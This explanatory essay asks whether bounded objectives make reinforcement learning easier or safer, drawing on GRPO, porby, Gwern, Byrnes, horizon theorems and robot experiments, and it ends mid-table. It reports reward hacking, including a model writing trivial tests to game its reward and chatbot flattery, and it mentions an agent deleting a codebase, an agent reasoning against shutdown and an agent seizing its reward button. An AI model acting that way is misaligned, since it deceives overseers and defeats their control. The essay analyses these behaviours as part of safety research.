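# Do bounded objectives help or hinder reinforcement learning?

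## What makes an objective open-ended, and what would bound it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. People choose the agent's objective, which determines what earns reward. An open-ended objective rewards a result, such as winning a game or making software work, and leaves the agent wide freedom in how to achieve it. A bounded objective adds limits. It may count only rewards that arrive soon, penalise side effects, stop giving reward after a certain amount, or keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust.

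### Reward, return and horizon

At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a new observation together with a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One run from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a repair to a piece of software, is an episode. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode. In the usual form, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, later rewards count for less:

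G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can have either 1 point now or 10 points twenty steps from now:

- With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2 points today, so the agent should wait.
- With γ = 0.9, it is worth about 1.2 points, and waiting wins narrowly.
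- With γ = 0.8, it is worth about 0.12 points, and the agent should take the single point.

The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count towards the choice of an action. A designer can fix it directly, by ending the sum of rewards after a set number of steps, or indirectly, through the discount factor γ. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and only 5 for γ = 0.8. Murphy notes that for a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds of foresight. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is usually called myopic.

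A discount factor γ below 1 can guide an agent better than γ = 1, as a toy example of Murphy's shows. Five squares lie in a line. The episode ends at either end, and only the bottom square gives a reward, of 1. At γ = 0, no action has any value except the final step into the goal. At γ = 1, a step away from the goal from the middle square is worth exactly as much as a step towards it, because the agent can always turn round and collect the same reward later. Only an intermediate value, such as γ = 0.9, makes the shorter route worth more and so shows the agent which way to go from the middle. Designers therefore often limit how much the future counts for reasons unrelated to safety, and "open-ended" and "bounded" are the two ends of a scale.

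### How reward changes the policy

The training procedure has to turn a return, which is a number, into changes in a network. In policy gradient methods, one large family, the agent runs its current policy with some randomness in its choices. The procedure adds up the rewards in each episode, then adjusts the network so that the actions in high-return episodes become more probable and the actions in low-return episodes less so. It repeats this many times.

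The basic procedure reinforces every action in a successful episode, whether or not it contributed to the success. If an agent plays forty good moves and one blunder and still wins, training reinforces the blunder too, and the blunder's poorer record becomes clear only over many games. Working out which of many actions caused a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. Because each episode provides such noisy evidence, plain policy gradients can learn slowly. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, an estimate of what the agent would have earned anyway, so that training reinforces actions followed by higher returns than usual.

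Much of the recent evidence about language models comes from one method of this kind, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token counts as an action and the whole answer as an episode. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Groups of about eight are common, though *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

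An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a problem reach the right answer and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *COPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of the method, explains that training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have scored about +2.6. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes training reinforce a rare success on a hard problem more strongly.

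GRPO has two weaknesses that matter for open-ended tasks. The first is that if every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *RePO* (2025), another variant, notes that this happens especially when tasks are far too easy or far too hard, so a model that fails at a long task every time learns nothing from the result. The second weakness, which motivates *FIPO* (2026), is that every token in a successful attempt receives the same score, whatever it contributed to the result, and an attempt at a long task can contain thousands of tokens.

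### Actions that pay only later

Instrumental actions earn no reward themselves, but an agent takes them because they make later reward more likely. Examples include developing a knight in chess and installing a library before writing the program that needs it. Instrumentality is the degree to which a trained model takes such actions to reach its goals, and training regimes differ greatly in how much instrumentality they require.

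Next-token prediction, the first and largest stage in training most language models, is at one extreme. The model receives existing text and assigns probabilities to the next token. Training immediately scores each prediction against the actual token. Because the text already exists, a prediction can't make the following token easier to guess, so an instrumental action would achieve nothing. By contrast, in a game that gives a reward only at the end, after several thousand moves, a winning policy consists almost entirely of instrumental actions. The reward requires only that those actions lead to a win.

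The same network can be trained first on prediction and then by reinforcement learning on whole answers. In the second stage, Murphy explains, the reward is typically zero for every token but the last, so an early token matters only through what it makes possible later. A task's length alone does not determine how much freedom the model has in reaching the reward. A thousand-step task that rewards each step for being done in the prescribed way leaves little freedom, while a two-step task can leave enough to cause trouble.

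### Why anyone would want a bound

Bounds matter mainly because rewards are imperfect. If the reward captured exactly what the designer wanted, a bound might still help the agent learn, but it could not improve on the best policy under that reward. Training nearly always uses a proxy reward, which only approximates the designer's aim. Chess is an exception because winning is clearly defined. Success in conversation or general computer work has no comparable definition, so designers rely on human ratings, automated tests or another model's judgement.

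Training on a proxy can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high proxy reward through behaviour the designer does not want. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent gets a small bonus for touching the ball, meant as encouragement, and may learn to touch it repeatedly without ever trying to win. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish hacks that take one step from hacks that take several. A chatbot performs a one-step hack when it agrees with a user's mistaken opinion and gets a good rating. In their multi-step example, a language model writes test cases for a program and then writes the program, with part of its reward depending on whether the program passes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which earned extra reward only because they made the second step trivial.

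Better learning algorithms do not fix this. Once the proxy and the aim differ, the policies with the highest return tend to be ones that exploit the difference, and a stronger learner is more likely to find them. Designers usually respond by changing the reward when somebody notices the bad behaviour, which works only as long as somebody notices. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats limits on optimisation as a complement to better oversight, because a limit might prevent a hack that no overseer would have detected. Several of these limits rest on the intuition that a hack takes more searching to find than the intended behaviour, which is plausible for elaborate schemes but much less so for flattery.

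### Four kinds of bound

The simplest bound limits how far into the future reward counts. In the test-case example, a designer can reward the tests only for how good they look as tests, so what happens when the program runs doesn't affect how the model learns to write them. This is called myopic training, and formally it means setting γ = 0, or using a horizon of one step. The bound restricts what training reinforces, but a policy trained this way can still behave sensibly over long stretches, much as a model trained to predict single tokens can write a coherent paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues also add an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later, which restores some foresight.

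An objective can also limit an agent's effects through an impact penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to how much an action changes the world or the agent's own future options. A warehouse robot might lose points for every shelf it knocks over on the way to a parcel. The kind of harm that worries supporters of such penalties has already occurred. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among irreversible actions that went beyond what users had anticipated. The remedy discussed there is sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can reach but, unlike an impact penalty, leaves the objective as open-ended as before.

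A designer can also bound the reward itself, with a cap or a point of satiation beyond which more of a good thing earns nothing extra. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent rewarded for making as many paper clips as possible turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. If the reward stopped at a hundred paper clips, the agent would gain nothing by making another. A related design, the satisficer, takes the first action that clears some threshold instead of looking for the best one.

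The last kind of bound limits how far training can move a policy from a reference policy, which is one already known and trusted. For example, a chatbot in training might lose reward whenever it strongly favours a word that the original model would hardly ever have used. This bound is already routine. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a coefficient (0.04 in that work) that sets the penalty's strength. Murphy writes that without some such term, the model can overfit to the reward function. In the iterative version of GRPO, however, the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round, so the penalty limits how far the model drifts in a round but puts no fixed limit on its total drift.

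These bounds can be combined, and each is a matter of degree. Ordinary language model training may already penalize distance from a reference while leaving effects and total reward unlimited.

### Ease of training and cost in capability

Whether a bounded objective makes training easier is a separate question from what it prevents the trained agent from doing, though the two are easily confused. It is reasonable to guess that an agent with a bounded objective would learn more reliably and from fewer attempts, since a smaller space for intermediate steps leaves fewer ways for training to go wrong.

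Answering one question does not answer the other. In Murphy's row of squares, the agent with γ = 0 has about the easiest learning problem possible, because only one action is worth learning. It can learn that action quickly, but from every other square it has no reason to prefer either direction. The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose the best route through a warehouse knocks nothing over. A penalty for knocking things over then does not make the best policy any worse, but a clumsy, untrained agent incurs it almost constantly and may learn to stand still before it finds the route.

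It is also hard to choose a baseline for measuring how much a bound sacrifices. Ideal bounds would exclude only the unwanted behaviour, but nobody knows how to state them for an open-ended task, and anyone who could would be close to stating the right reward. Designers therefore use cruder limits, which also exclude good strategies. In its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Rewarding a strategy that nobody understood was still safe because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent restricted to plans its overseers can understand will miss excellent plans as well as harmful ones.

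The size of that loss depends on how performance is measured. In the test-case experiment, the myopically trained model earned less of the proxy reward used in training than the ordinary model did, but its programs did much better on high-quality tests that it had not written itself.

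## Why might an objective with less room for intermediate steps be easier to learn?

The idea that less freedom could make training easier appears in a series of 2023 posts by porby, a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality. He set out to explain why text predictors rarely act like the relentless agents in thought experiments about AI risk, even though both can be described mathematically as maximising a utility function. porby attributed the difference to instrumentality, which a long game requires and text prediction doesn't. His follow-up post, *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* (2023), explains why training would produce that difference. A simulator, in forum usage, is a model trained to predict text, which can continue a passage in the manner of whoever seems to have written it.

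### What frequent grading rules out

Many goals can fit the behaviour that earned reward in training. An agent rewarded for reaching a door may have learned to head for the door, for the light coming through it, or for the north side of the room. porby calls these goals "training-compatible". Every extra grade in a new situation rules out some of them. A text predictor is graded on every token, trillions in all, so he expects few undesirable goals to remain after training. A single reward at the end of a long task rules out far fewer goals.

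Frequent grades also indicate how to adjust the network during training. This second effect influences how easy training is, while the first influences what kind of model it produces. porby tends to discuss the two effects together, and in his main example they occur together.

In his October 2023 *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" (his name for systems with no standing preferences about the outside world), porby describes a two-legged figure learning to move in a physics simulator under two different rewards. Under the first, it earns 100 points if it ever passes a distant line and nothing otherwise. Under the second, every movement earns something, depending on how closely it matches recordings of people walking, how much energy it uses, which parts of the body touch the ground and how much progress it makes. With the first reward, the figure might flop along like a fish, or exploit a bug that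 launches it sideways at Mach 7. porby writes that "our expectations about its behavior are almost as sparse as the reward function". The figure would most likely never reach the line and so learn nothing, but porby asks readers in a footnote to pretend that the training would succeed.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the second reward includes recordings of the answer. Somebody had to make those recordings and decide how much each part of the reward should count. A frequent reward without such information can quickly teach the wrong thing, as with the bonus for touching the ball in Murphy's football example. Text prediction is unusual because the text itself provides an accurate grade for every step.

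A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The average is about 0.8 bits per attempt if a model succeeds a quarter of the time, and about 0.08 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A model trained to predict text gets a separate target for each token, so a thousand-token text gives it a thousand targets. Part of the advantage that porby attributes to low instrumentality may therefore come from having more information to learn from.

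### Why a predictor gains nothing by planning

Since a prediction can't make later tokens easier to guess, planning gains a text predictor nothing. It also has a cost, which shows up in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it is

L = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If it moves some of that probability to another token, perhaps one that would serve as a hint to itself, and leaves 0.4 on the correct one, the loss rises to about 0.92. The later terms, which depend on the real text, don't change. The *FAQ* sums this up: "The value of instrumental behavior isn’t visible to the optimizer, only the harm is."

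Suppose the model reads back its own tokens and earns points for correct predictions over a whole episode. Training then reinforces token t based on rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ and so on. A token that loses one point now and gains three later has a net gain of two points, so this objective permits planning.

The argument covers only outputs. Inside the network, computation on early tokens feeds into later predictions, and training does reward that. So porby distinguishes a model that takes the future into account from one that acts in order to change it. He also suspects that too much room for intermediate steps inside the network could undo the benefit. The FAQ describes a hypothetical network containing a simulated kingdom, where a hero spends years on a quest before delivering each prediction. Grading the predictions would do little to constrain the goals of the kingdom's inhabitants.

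Reinforcement learning can also use an objective that leaves little room for intermediate steps. A designer could choose rewards that reproduce the effect of next-token training, though less efficiently. In a reply under his second post, porby describes doing this through reward shaping, the common practice of adding small rewards on the way to a distant one. A simulated walker that must reach a far-off point might first get a reward for speed in the right direction, then another for moving like a person, and so on until every possible movement has its own informative reward.

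Other objectives lie in between. If a critic, a second model, scores a long passage and that score counts towards the early tokens, choosing those tokens becomes partly instrumental. If the model must explore a dungeon, find clues and fight monsters before it can predict a token, nearly everything it does is instrumental, even though the reward is still for a good prediction. porby describes instrumentality as space in which the optimiser can run free. He expects more of it to produce stranger and sometimes more capable solutions.

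### What porby claims about capability and training

porby concedes that his preferred objectives may cost capability. An objective with minimal instrumentality may produce a weaker model than one with wider bounds, provided that somebody has specified the wider bounds correctly. He regards this as a necessary trade-off for as long as nobody knows how to specify them.

In its simplest form the concession is just mathematics. Let N be the set of policies that a narrow objective allows, W the larger set that correct wide bounds allow, and J(π) a measure of how well policy π does what the designer wants. If W contains everything in N, then

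max J(π) over W ≥ max J(π) over N.

This compares the best policy in W with the best policy in N. Training starts from one policy and changes it through noisy updates, usually guided by a proxy reward, without checking every policy in the set. It may therefore end up with a worse policy in W than it would have found in N.

He also wrote that reinforcement learning in a sufficiently unconstrained environment tends to produce either complete failure or bizarre and useless behaviour. Some of the strongest agents instead rely on a non-instrumental world model, a network that has learned to predict what happens without trying to bring anything about. According to the FAQ, getting useful results often requires either reward shaping or limiting reinforcement learning to a fairly thin layer on top of a strong predictive model.

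porby offered this as a conjecture. A footnote to the second post says only that it would not surprise him if low instrumentality often made a given level of capability easier to reach, and calls this a happy accident. The next footnote mentions experiments he was working on, asks readers to run their own and admits that very little data existed. The pattern he noticed is real but has other explanations, the most obvious being that text is plentiful and prediction can use all of it. A fair test would hold the starting model and the information in the reward roughly constant and vary only the freedom over intermediate steps.

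### Gwern's case for agents

The best-known argument against limiting AI systems in this way predates porby's posts. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky proposed building "tool AI" that would work like Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that agents would be both more economically valuable and more intelligent than tools.

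The economic half of Gwern's argument concerns speed and cost. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole system. Gwern also cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. The human partners contributed a good deal at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. These are reasons to want agents, but they have no bearing on whether agents are easy to train.

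On intelligence, Gwern gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. This is the same inequality as before, which porby already concedes. Gwern adds two conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a horizon long enough for exploration to pay off. Those conditions assume that much of the training problem is already solved. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

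His best evidence is that learning can be easier when the learner chooses its own data. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to bring the error down to ε. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the interval each time and needs only about log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten questions instead of a thousand examples. Choosing also helps in harder problems, such as a robot arm learning to grip. Random movements would almost never produce a successful grip, so a fixed collection of them might contain nothing to learn from, while an agent that chooses its own movements can build on its best attempt so far. This counts against any simple rule that less room for intermediate steps makes an objective easier to learn.

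Many of Gwern's other examples are compatible with porby's view. Gwern counts attention, the mechanism a network uses to focus on the relevant parts of its input, as a kind of action. But language models learn attention from ordinary next-token prediction, which grades them on every token, so a bounded objective can already allow much of what Gwern calls agency.

AlphaGo is evidence for both sides. It began by predicting the moves in records of human games, which gave reinforcement learning a place to start, and Gwern reports that reinforcement learning through self-play then lifted it from professional to superhuman strength. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero fits porby's argument less well, because it started from random play and received a reward only for the result of each game. But games make learning easier in ways that most tasks don't. The rules were exact, and the program could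 use them to search ahead. An opponent of equal strength also kept either side from losing every time, so the reward was usually informative even though it came late.

porby answers the economic argument in the *FAQ*. He accepts that competition favours agents and that a strong optimiser aimed at a goal will beat a system that isn't optimising for it. His reply is that few users can state their goals precisely enough to benefit. An optimiser that exploits whatever they left out is useless to them as well as dangerous, and they will notice and choose something else. He illustrates this with a graph that, as he says himself, has no data behind it. The reply is persuasive for a request such as "improve my company" and much less so for tasks with a dependable test of success, where a developer can let the optimiser loose and keep what passes.

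### Building an agent out of an imitator

A commenter on porby's second post warned that an AI that can imitate a conversation could perhaps imitate a committee of ten clever people, talking at a thousand times normal speed and making plans for the real world. If the committee had an internet connection and tools for improving its own AI, it would be close to an agent that optimises the world, even though nobody trained it as one. A user could also prompt the imagined people to want to destroy humanity.

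porby agreed. He regards low instrumentality as necessary for one route to safety and nowhere near sufficient. The attraction, for him, is that an ideal predictor has no reason to hide how it works, so researchers have a chance of understanding it before somebody builds something worse on top.

The objection doesn't affect the argument about ease of training, and it even supports porby's argument about capability. If people can get long-range plans out of a model trained by imitation with dense feedback, then the narrow training objective limits capability less than it seemed to. The model can still take the missing intermediate steps when it is in use, although the training objective no longer bounds them.

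### Could better algorithms learn from rare rewards?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, challenges the claim about training most directly. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) is his response to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning who expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Byrnes shares that expectation and is alarmed by it. He concludes that short-term rewards might make such agents safer, but only by making them unable to form good long-term plans. He finds the myopic training that Farquhar and colleagues tested too limiting for the same reason.

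In the discussion below the post, Byrnes argues that sparse rewards are a problem today because of the limits of current algorithms. A better algorithm would produce an agent that makes long, layered plans in a complicated world from rare rewards and relatively little data. He says nobody has invented one yet, but he expects somebody will because he considers it a prerequisite for human-level AI. If he is right, the training advantage of bounded objectives is temporary, but they will still reduce capability.

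Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. A commenter objected that evolution needed at least 10⁴² computing operations to make people good at learning from sparse reward, far more than any company could afford. Byrnes replied that the right comparison is with what one person learns in a lifetime, which takes a modest amount of computation. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully support his claim, because a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped. People are also not a clear case of learning from sparse reward, since Byrnes himself lists pain and eating when hungry among the brain's built-in rewards, and those arrive many times a day.

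porby has met a similar challenge by saying that any method that makes a distant reward learnable, such as a strong world model, is itself guidance for the optimiser. This saves the claim at some cost to its content. If every success counts as guided, then "unguided search fails" can never turn out false. The useful version of the conjecture concerns amounts: for a given starting model and level of performance, does a narrower objective need less data and computation?

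In a footnote to the *FAQ*, porby also identified a way his own rule could weaken. He noted that training on distant, sparse rewards usually fails from scratch but succeeds more often on a model that is already highly capable. He thought this increased the risk, but suspected that such training would still collapse into uselessness before it produced anything dangerous. His observation about capable models has held up well. Training language models on outcome rewards with methods such as GRPO is now routine, and it works because the model already gets some answers right. We can therefore learn little about this kind of training from the failures porby had in mind.

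The same discussion under Byrnes's post considered whether imperfect rewards might also limit capability. The commenter who had brought up evolution suggested that AI researchers trained by reinforcement learning might learn to write papers that look good and code that scores well, none of which works, and that progress would then stall until somebody solved reward hacking. Byrnes thought developers could avoid this by delaying the reward. For example, they could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars and press the reward button only once the money is in the bank. He acknowledged that this makes the reward sparser, so it works only if the algorithm can learn from sparse reward. It also stops working once the agent can seize the button. Developers who lack the algorithm he predicts have to reward something that happens sooner, which is usually a cruder proxy.

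### Does dense feedback limit instrumental drives?

In other threads, LessWrong users have extended porby's reasoning from ease of training to safety. One argues that people are a misleading model for AI because evolution rewarded little except leaving descendants. That signal is very sparse over a lifetime, so it left enormous room for drives such as the pursuit of power. AI developers give feedback far more often and control the training data. On this view, trained agents will still pursue subgoals, but mostly local ones connected with the task. The same user expected training on sparse rewards to remain uncompetitive until AI had automated alignment research.

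One reply was that useful work requires subgoals, and that an agent flexible enough to invent new ones for a new problem could also work out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing. Frequent grades in training would not obviously stop it from reasoning this way, because the reasoning is correct. Another was that developers were already moving away from frequent feedback. They might reward a model only for a complete formal proof, for winning a text-based game or for correctly predicting a program's output.

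On the second point, the two sides meant different things by "sparse" rewards. The optimist meant goals that take one to ten years with no reward along the way. The sceptic was comparing chess, where the reward comes at the end of a game, with human ratings of single chatbot answers. Much current language model training has sparse rewards by the sceptic's standard, and it evidently works.

Chess also shows that the timing of rewards doesn't by itself determine whether a system is safe. A chess program is rewarded only at the end of the game, and almost all its moves are instrumental, but it seeks advantage only on the board because nothing else can affect its result. A language model agent with a late reward and access to a company's computers has many more ways to influence whether it succeeds.

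## Does a longer horizon make reinforcement learning harder?

porby and Byrnes disagree about how long the difficulty of learning from distant rewards will last, but both take the difficulty itself for granted. Theorists and robotics researchers have examined it directly. A long horizon can cause trouble in two separate ways. The agent may never come across the reward at all, or it may have plenty of examples of success and still fail to work out how much each early action is worth.

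### The combination lock

The usual illustration is a toy problem called the combination lock, a row of H states with two actions in each. One action takes the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the start. The right action varies between states without any pattern, and the agent succeeds only by reaching the end of the row.

An agent that acts at random opens the lock in one run with probability 2⁻ᴴ, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten states and 1 in a million for twenty. On average it needs about 2.1 million actions to open a twenty-state lock. A policy gradient method that starts from random play has the same problem. If GRPO sampled eight attempts per group on the twenty-state lock, only about one group in 130,000 would contain a success to learn from.

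The lock is so hard because one mistake undoes all earlier progress, and its length alone doesn't explain the difficulty. If the wrong action left the agent where it was instead of sending it back, the reward would still come only at the end, after at least twenty steps. But random play would need two tries per state on average, so it would get through in about forty actions.

Even the original lock is easy for an agent that keeps records. Whenever an action returns it to the start, it records the other action as the correct one for that state. It fails at most once per state, so it opens a twenty-state lock in at most 230 actions. Forty states take at most 860 actions, compared with about 2.2 trillion for random play. This agent learns from where its actions lead, before it receives any reward. A designer could give similar information to a simpler learner by rewarding each correct step.

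### Theorems about long horizons

Theorists measure difficulty by sample complexity, the number of episodes an algorithm needs to find a policy within some margin ε of the best one. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal noted that researchers regarded long horizons as very challenging, yet in the best theorems of the time, sample complexity depended on the horizon only superficially. They suspected that the theorems' technical assumptions had removed the difficulty.

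The main suspected source of difficulty was an assumption about the size of rewards, as *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) explains. To compare short and long tasks fairly, theorists scale the rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. Most earlier work did this by limiting the reward at every step to 1/H. In a hundred-step episode, no step could then earn more than 0.01. A lock with a single reward at the end would be worth only 0.01 in total, so an algorithm with a permitted margin of 0.05 could ignore it. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total, so that the whole reward could arrive at the last step. They conjectured that, under this assumption, the number of episodes needed must grow polynomially with H (like some power of H), even for a fixed number of states and actions.

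Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 by finding an algorithm that needs far fewer episodes. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the number of episodes grows with the horizon H only as the cube of log H, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and 1/ε. If the horizon grows from a thousand steps to a million, the cubed logarithm rises eightfold.

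The proof constructs a list of candidate policies that includes a nearly optimal one for any environment of the given size. The algorithm can reuse episodes collected under one policy to evaluate others, so the number of episodes it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length. That length grows like a power of H, so the number of episodes grows only like log H.

Li and colleagues then removed the remaining dependence. Their algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − δ after at most

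(|S||A|)^O(|S|) × log(1/δ) / ε⁵

episodes, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. H doesn't appear in the formula, but the number of states is now in the exponent. For twenty states and two actions, 40²⁰ is already about 10³², and the O in the exponent stands for an unknown constant that could make it larger. They say openly that they made no attempt to improve the dependence on the number of states. The result settles a question of principle and has no direct practical use.

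The lock doesn't contradict these theorems. They hold the number of states fixed while the horizon grows, whereas a longer lock has more states. They also concern algorithms that explore systematically. One such algorithm, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, assumes that an action it has seldom tried may turn out to be good. In the lock, this leads it back to the furthest state it has reached to try something new there. Li and colleagues give its episode count as

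(|S||A|/ε² + |S|²|A|/ε) × a power of log H.

With ε = 0.1, the part in brackets is 12,000 for a twenty-state lock and 40,000 for a forty-state one. Doubling the number of states roughly triples the guarantee but makes success by random play a million times rarer.

There are two reasons not to read too much into these results. The first is that they are measured in episodes, and a longer episode takes more actions. In a million actions, an agent can complete 100,000 ten-step tasks but only 100 tasks of ten thousand steps. If both kinds of task need the same number of episodes, the long one still needs a thousand times as many actions.

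The second is that the theorems cover only environments whose states an algorithm can list one by one. An agent that spends a million steps among ten states visits each of them many times and can learn from the repetition. A language model writing an answer never returns to an earlier state, because each token makes the text longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000ᴴ possible texts of length H, so a longer horizon always adds states. No algorithm can visit them all, so a neural network has to generalise from the texts it has seen. The theorems don't establish how well it can do that over a long horizon.

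### A billion steps of robot data

The best evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found that long horizons caused trouble even when the agent didn't have to explore. The experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act until the final test.

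The experiments used four hard simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm has to solve a version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which each button press also changes the neighbouring lights. One puzzle has 20 buttons and the other has 24. In the fourth task, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The agent is told which final state to reach and gets no credit for partial progress.

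For each task, scripted controllers produced up to a billion transitions, each one action and its result. The controllers were not given the test goals. They moved cubes to random places, pressed buttons in arbitrary order or walked to random points in the maze. To make the conditions as favourable as they could, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that might have required skills missing from the recordings.

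They trained four standard methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. No method solved all four tasks, and none ever completed the eight-cube task. In several cases performance levelled off early. On the 20-button puzzle, implicit Q-learning succeeded in 8% of tests with a million transitions, 20% with ten million and 19% with a billion. With a billion, it solved one of the five test goals almost every time and never solved the other four.

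Park and colleagues tried many other remedies. They enlarged the networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days of training and improved some results but was not enough to master the tasks. They also tried Transformers (the architecture behind language models), larger batches, different learning rates and five times as much training. A few of these changes helped in the maze, but none helped on every task.

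The same methods did improve with more data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recordings probably weren't the problem. But this doesn't show that the horizon was the cause, because eight cubes take longer to move than two and also have far more possible arrangements. To isolate the horizon, Park and colleagues went back to the combination lock.

### How errors build up over a long horizon

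Their explanation centres on temporal-difference (TD) learning, which two of the four standard methods use. In TD learning, a network estimates the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The usual name for this estimate is Q(s, a). After seeing an action earn reward r and lead to state s′, the training procedure moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The target is one real reward plus the network's own estimate of everything that follows. This lets an agent learn from fragments of experience without waiting for the end of an episode, and combine a good beginning from one recording with a good ending from another.

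The drawback is that an error in one estimate becomes part of the target for the state before it, and so on back to the start. If each step added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the estimates at the start of a lock with 512 states would be wrong by about 51.

The agent would still choose correctly if both actions had the same error, but the errors can differ. The difference in value between the right and wrong actions is also smallest where the errors are largest. In Park and colleagues' version of the lock, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. A wrong action at the first state wastes a single step, so the two actions differ by only one point out of about 500. A wrong action near the end loses hundreds of points and is much easier to recognise.

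One remedy is to use n-step returns. The target then contains n recorded rewards in a row, followed by a single estimate:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a′).

With n = 64, the chain through a 512-state lock has 8 links instead of 512, so an error of 0.1 per link adds up to 0.8. The correct values don't change, so the network still has to learn the same function.

Park and colleagues trained 1-step and 64-step versions of a standard TD algorithm on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. Both learned from recordings that covered every state and action evenly, so neither had to discover the combination by luck. The 1-step version's success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the 1-step estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates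 made little difference.

This is good evidence that long chains of estimates cause a problem separate from exploration. However, half of the 64-step version's recordings consisted of 64 correct actions in a row, which random play would produce about once in 10¹⁹ tries. Park and colleagues found that the 1-step version did no better on the same recordings, so the data don't explain that version's failure. The 64-step version's success does depend on the data, because an n-step return counts whatever the recorded agent did over those n steps. It is therefore reliable only if short stretches of the recordings are close to the best possible behaviour.

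Error accumulation also affects some kinds of training much more than others. Park and colleagues point out that next-token prediction avoids it because the target for every token comes from real text. GRPO avoids it too because it scores each attempt by its actual result, although its credit assignment is crude. We therefore can't infer from the robot results how quickly the performance of a language model trained with GRPO declines as its tasks get longer.

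### Gains from shortening the horizon

Park and colleagues then shortened the horizon in two ways on the robot tasks. First, they added n-step returns, with n set to 25 or 50, to SAC+BC, a method that learns values by TD and chooses high-value actions while staying close to the recorded ones.

The second kind splits the policy into two networks. One picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and the other chooses the movements to reach it. Each task is simpler than choosing an arm's next movement directly from the final arrangement of eight cubes. Park and colleagues first tested this with pure imitation, where both networks copy the recordings.

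They also designed a method, SHARSA, that combines the two ideas. One network, trained by imitation, generates 32 candidate subgoals. A second, trained with n-step returns, estimates which of them is most useful for reaching the final goal, and a third selects actions to reach that subgoal. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Task and number of transitions | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with n-step returns | Imitation | Two-level imitation | SHARSA |
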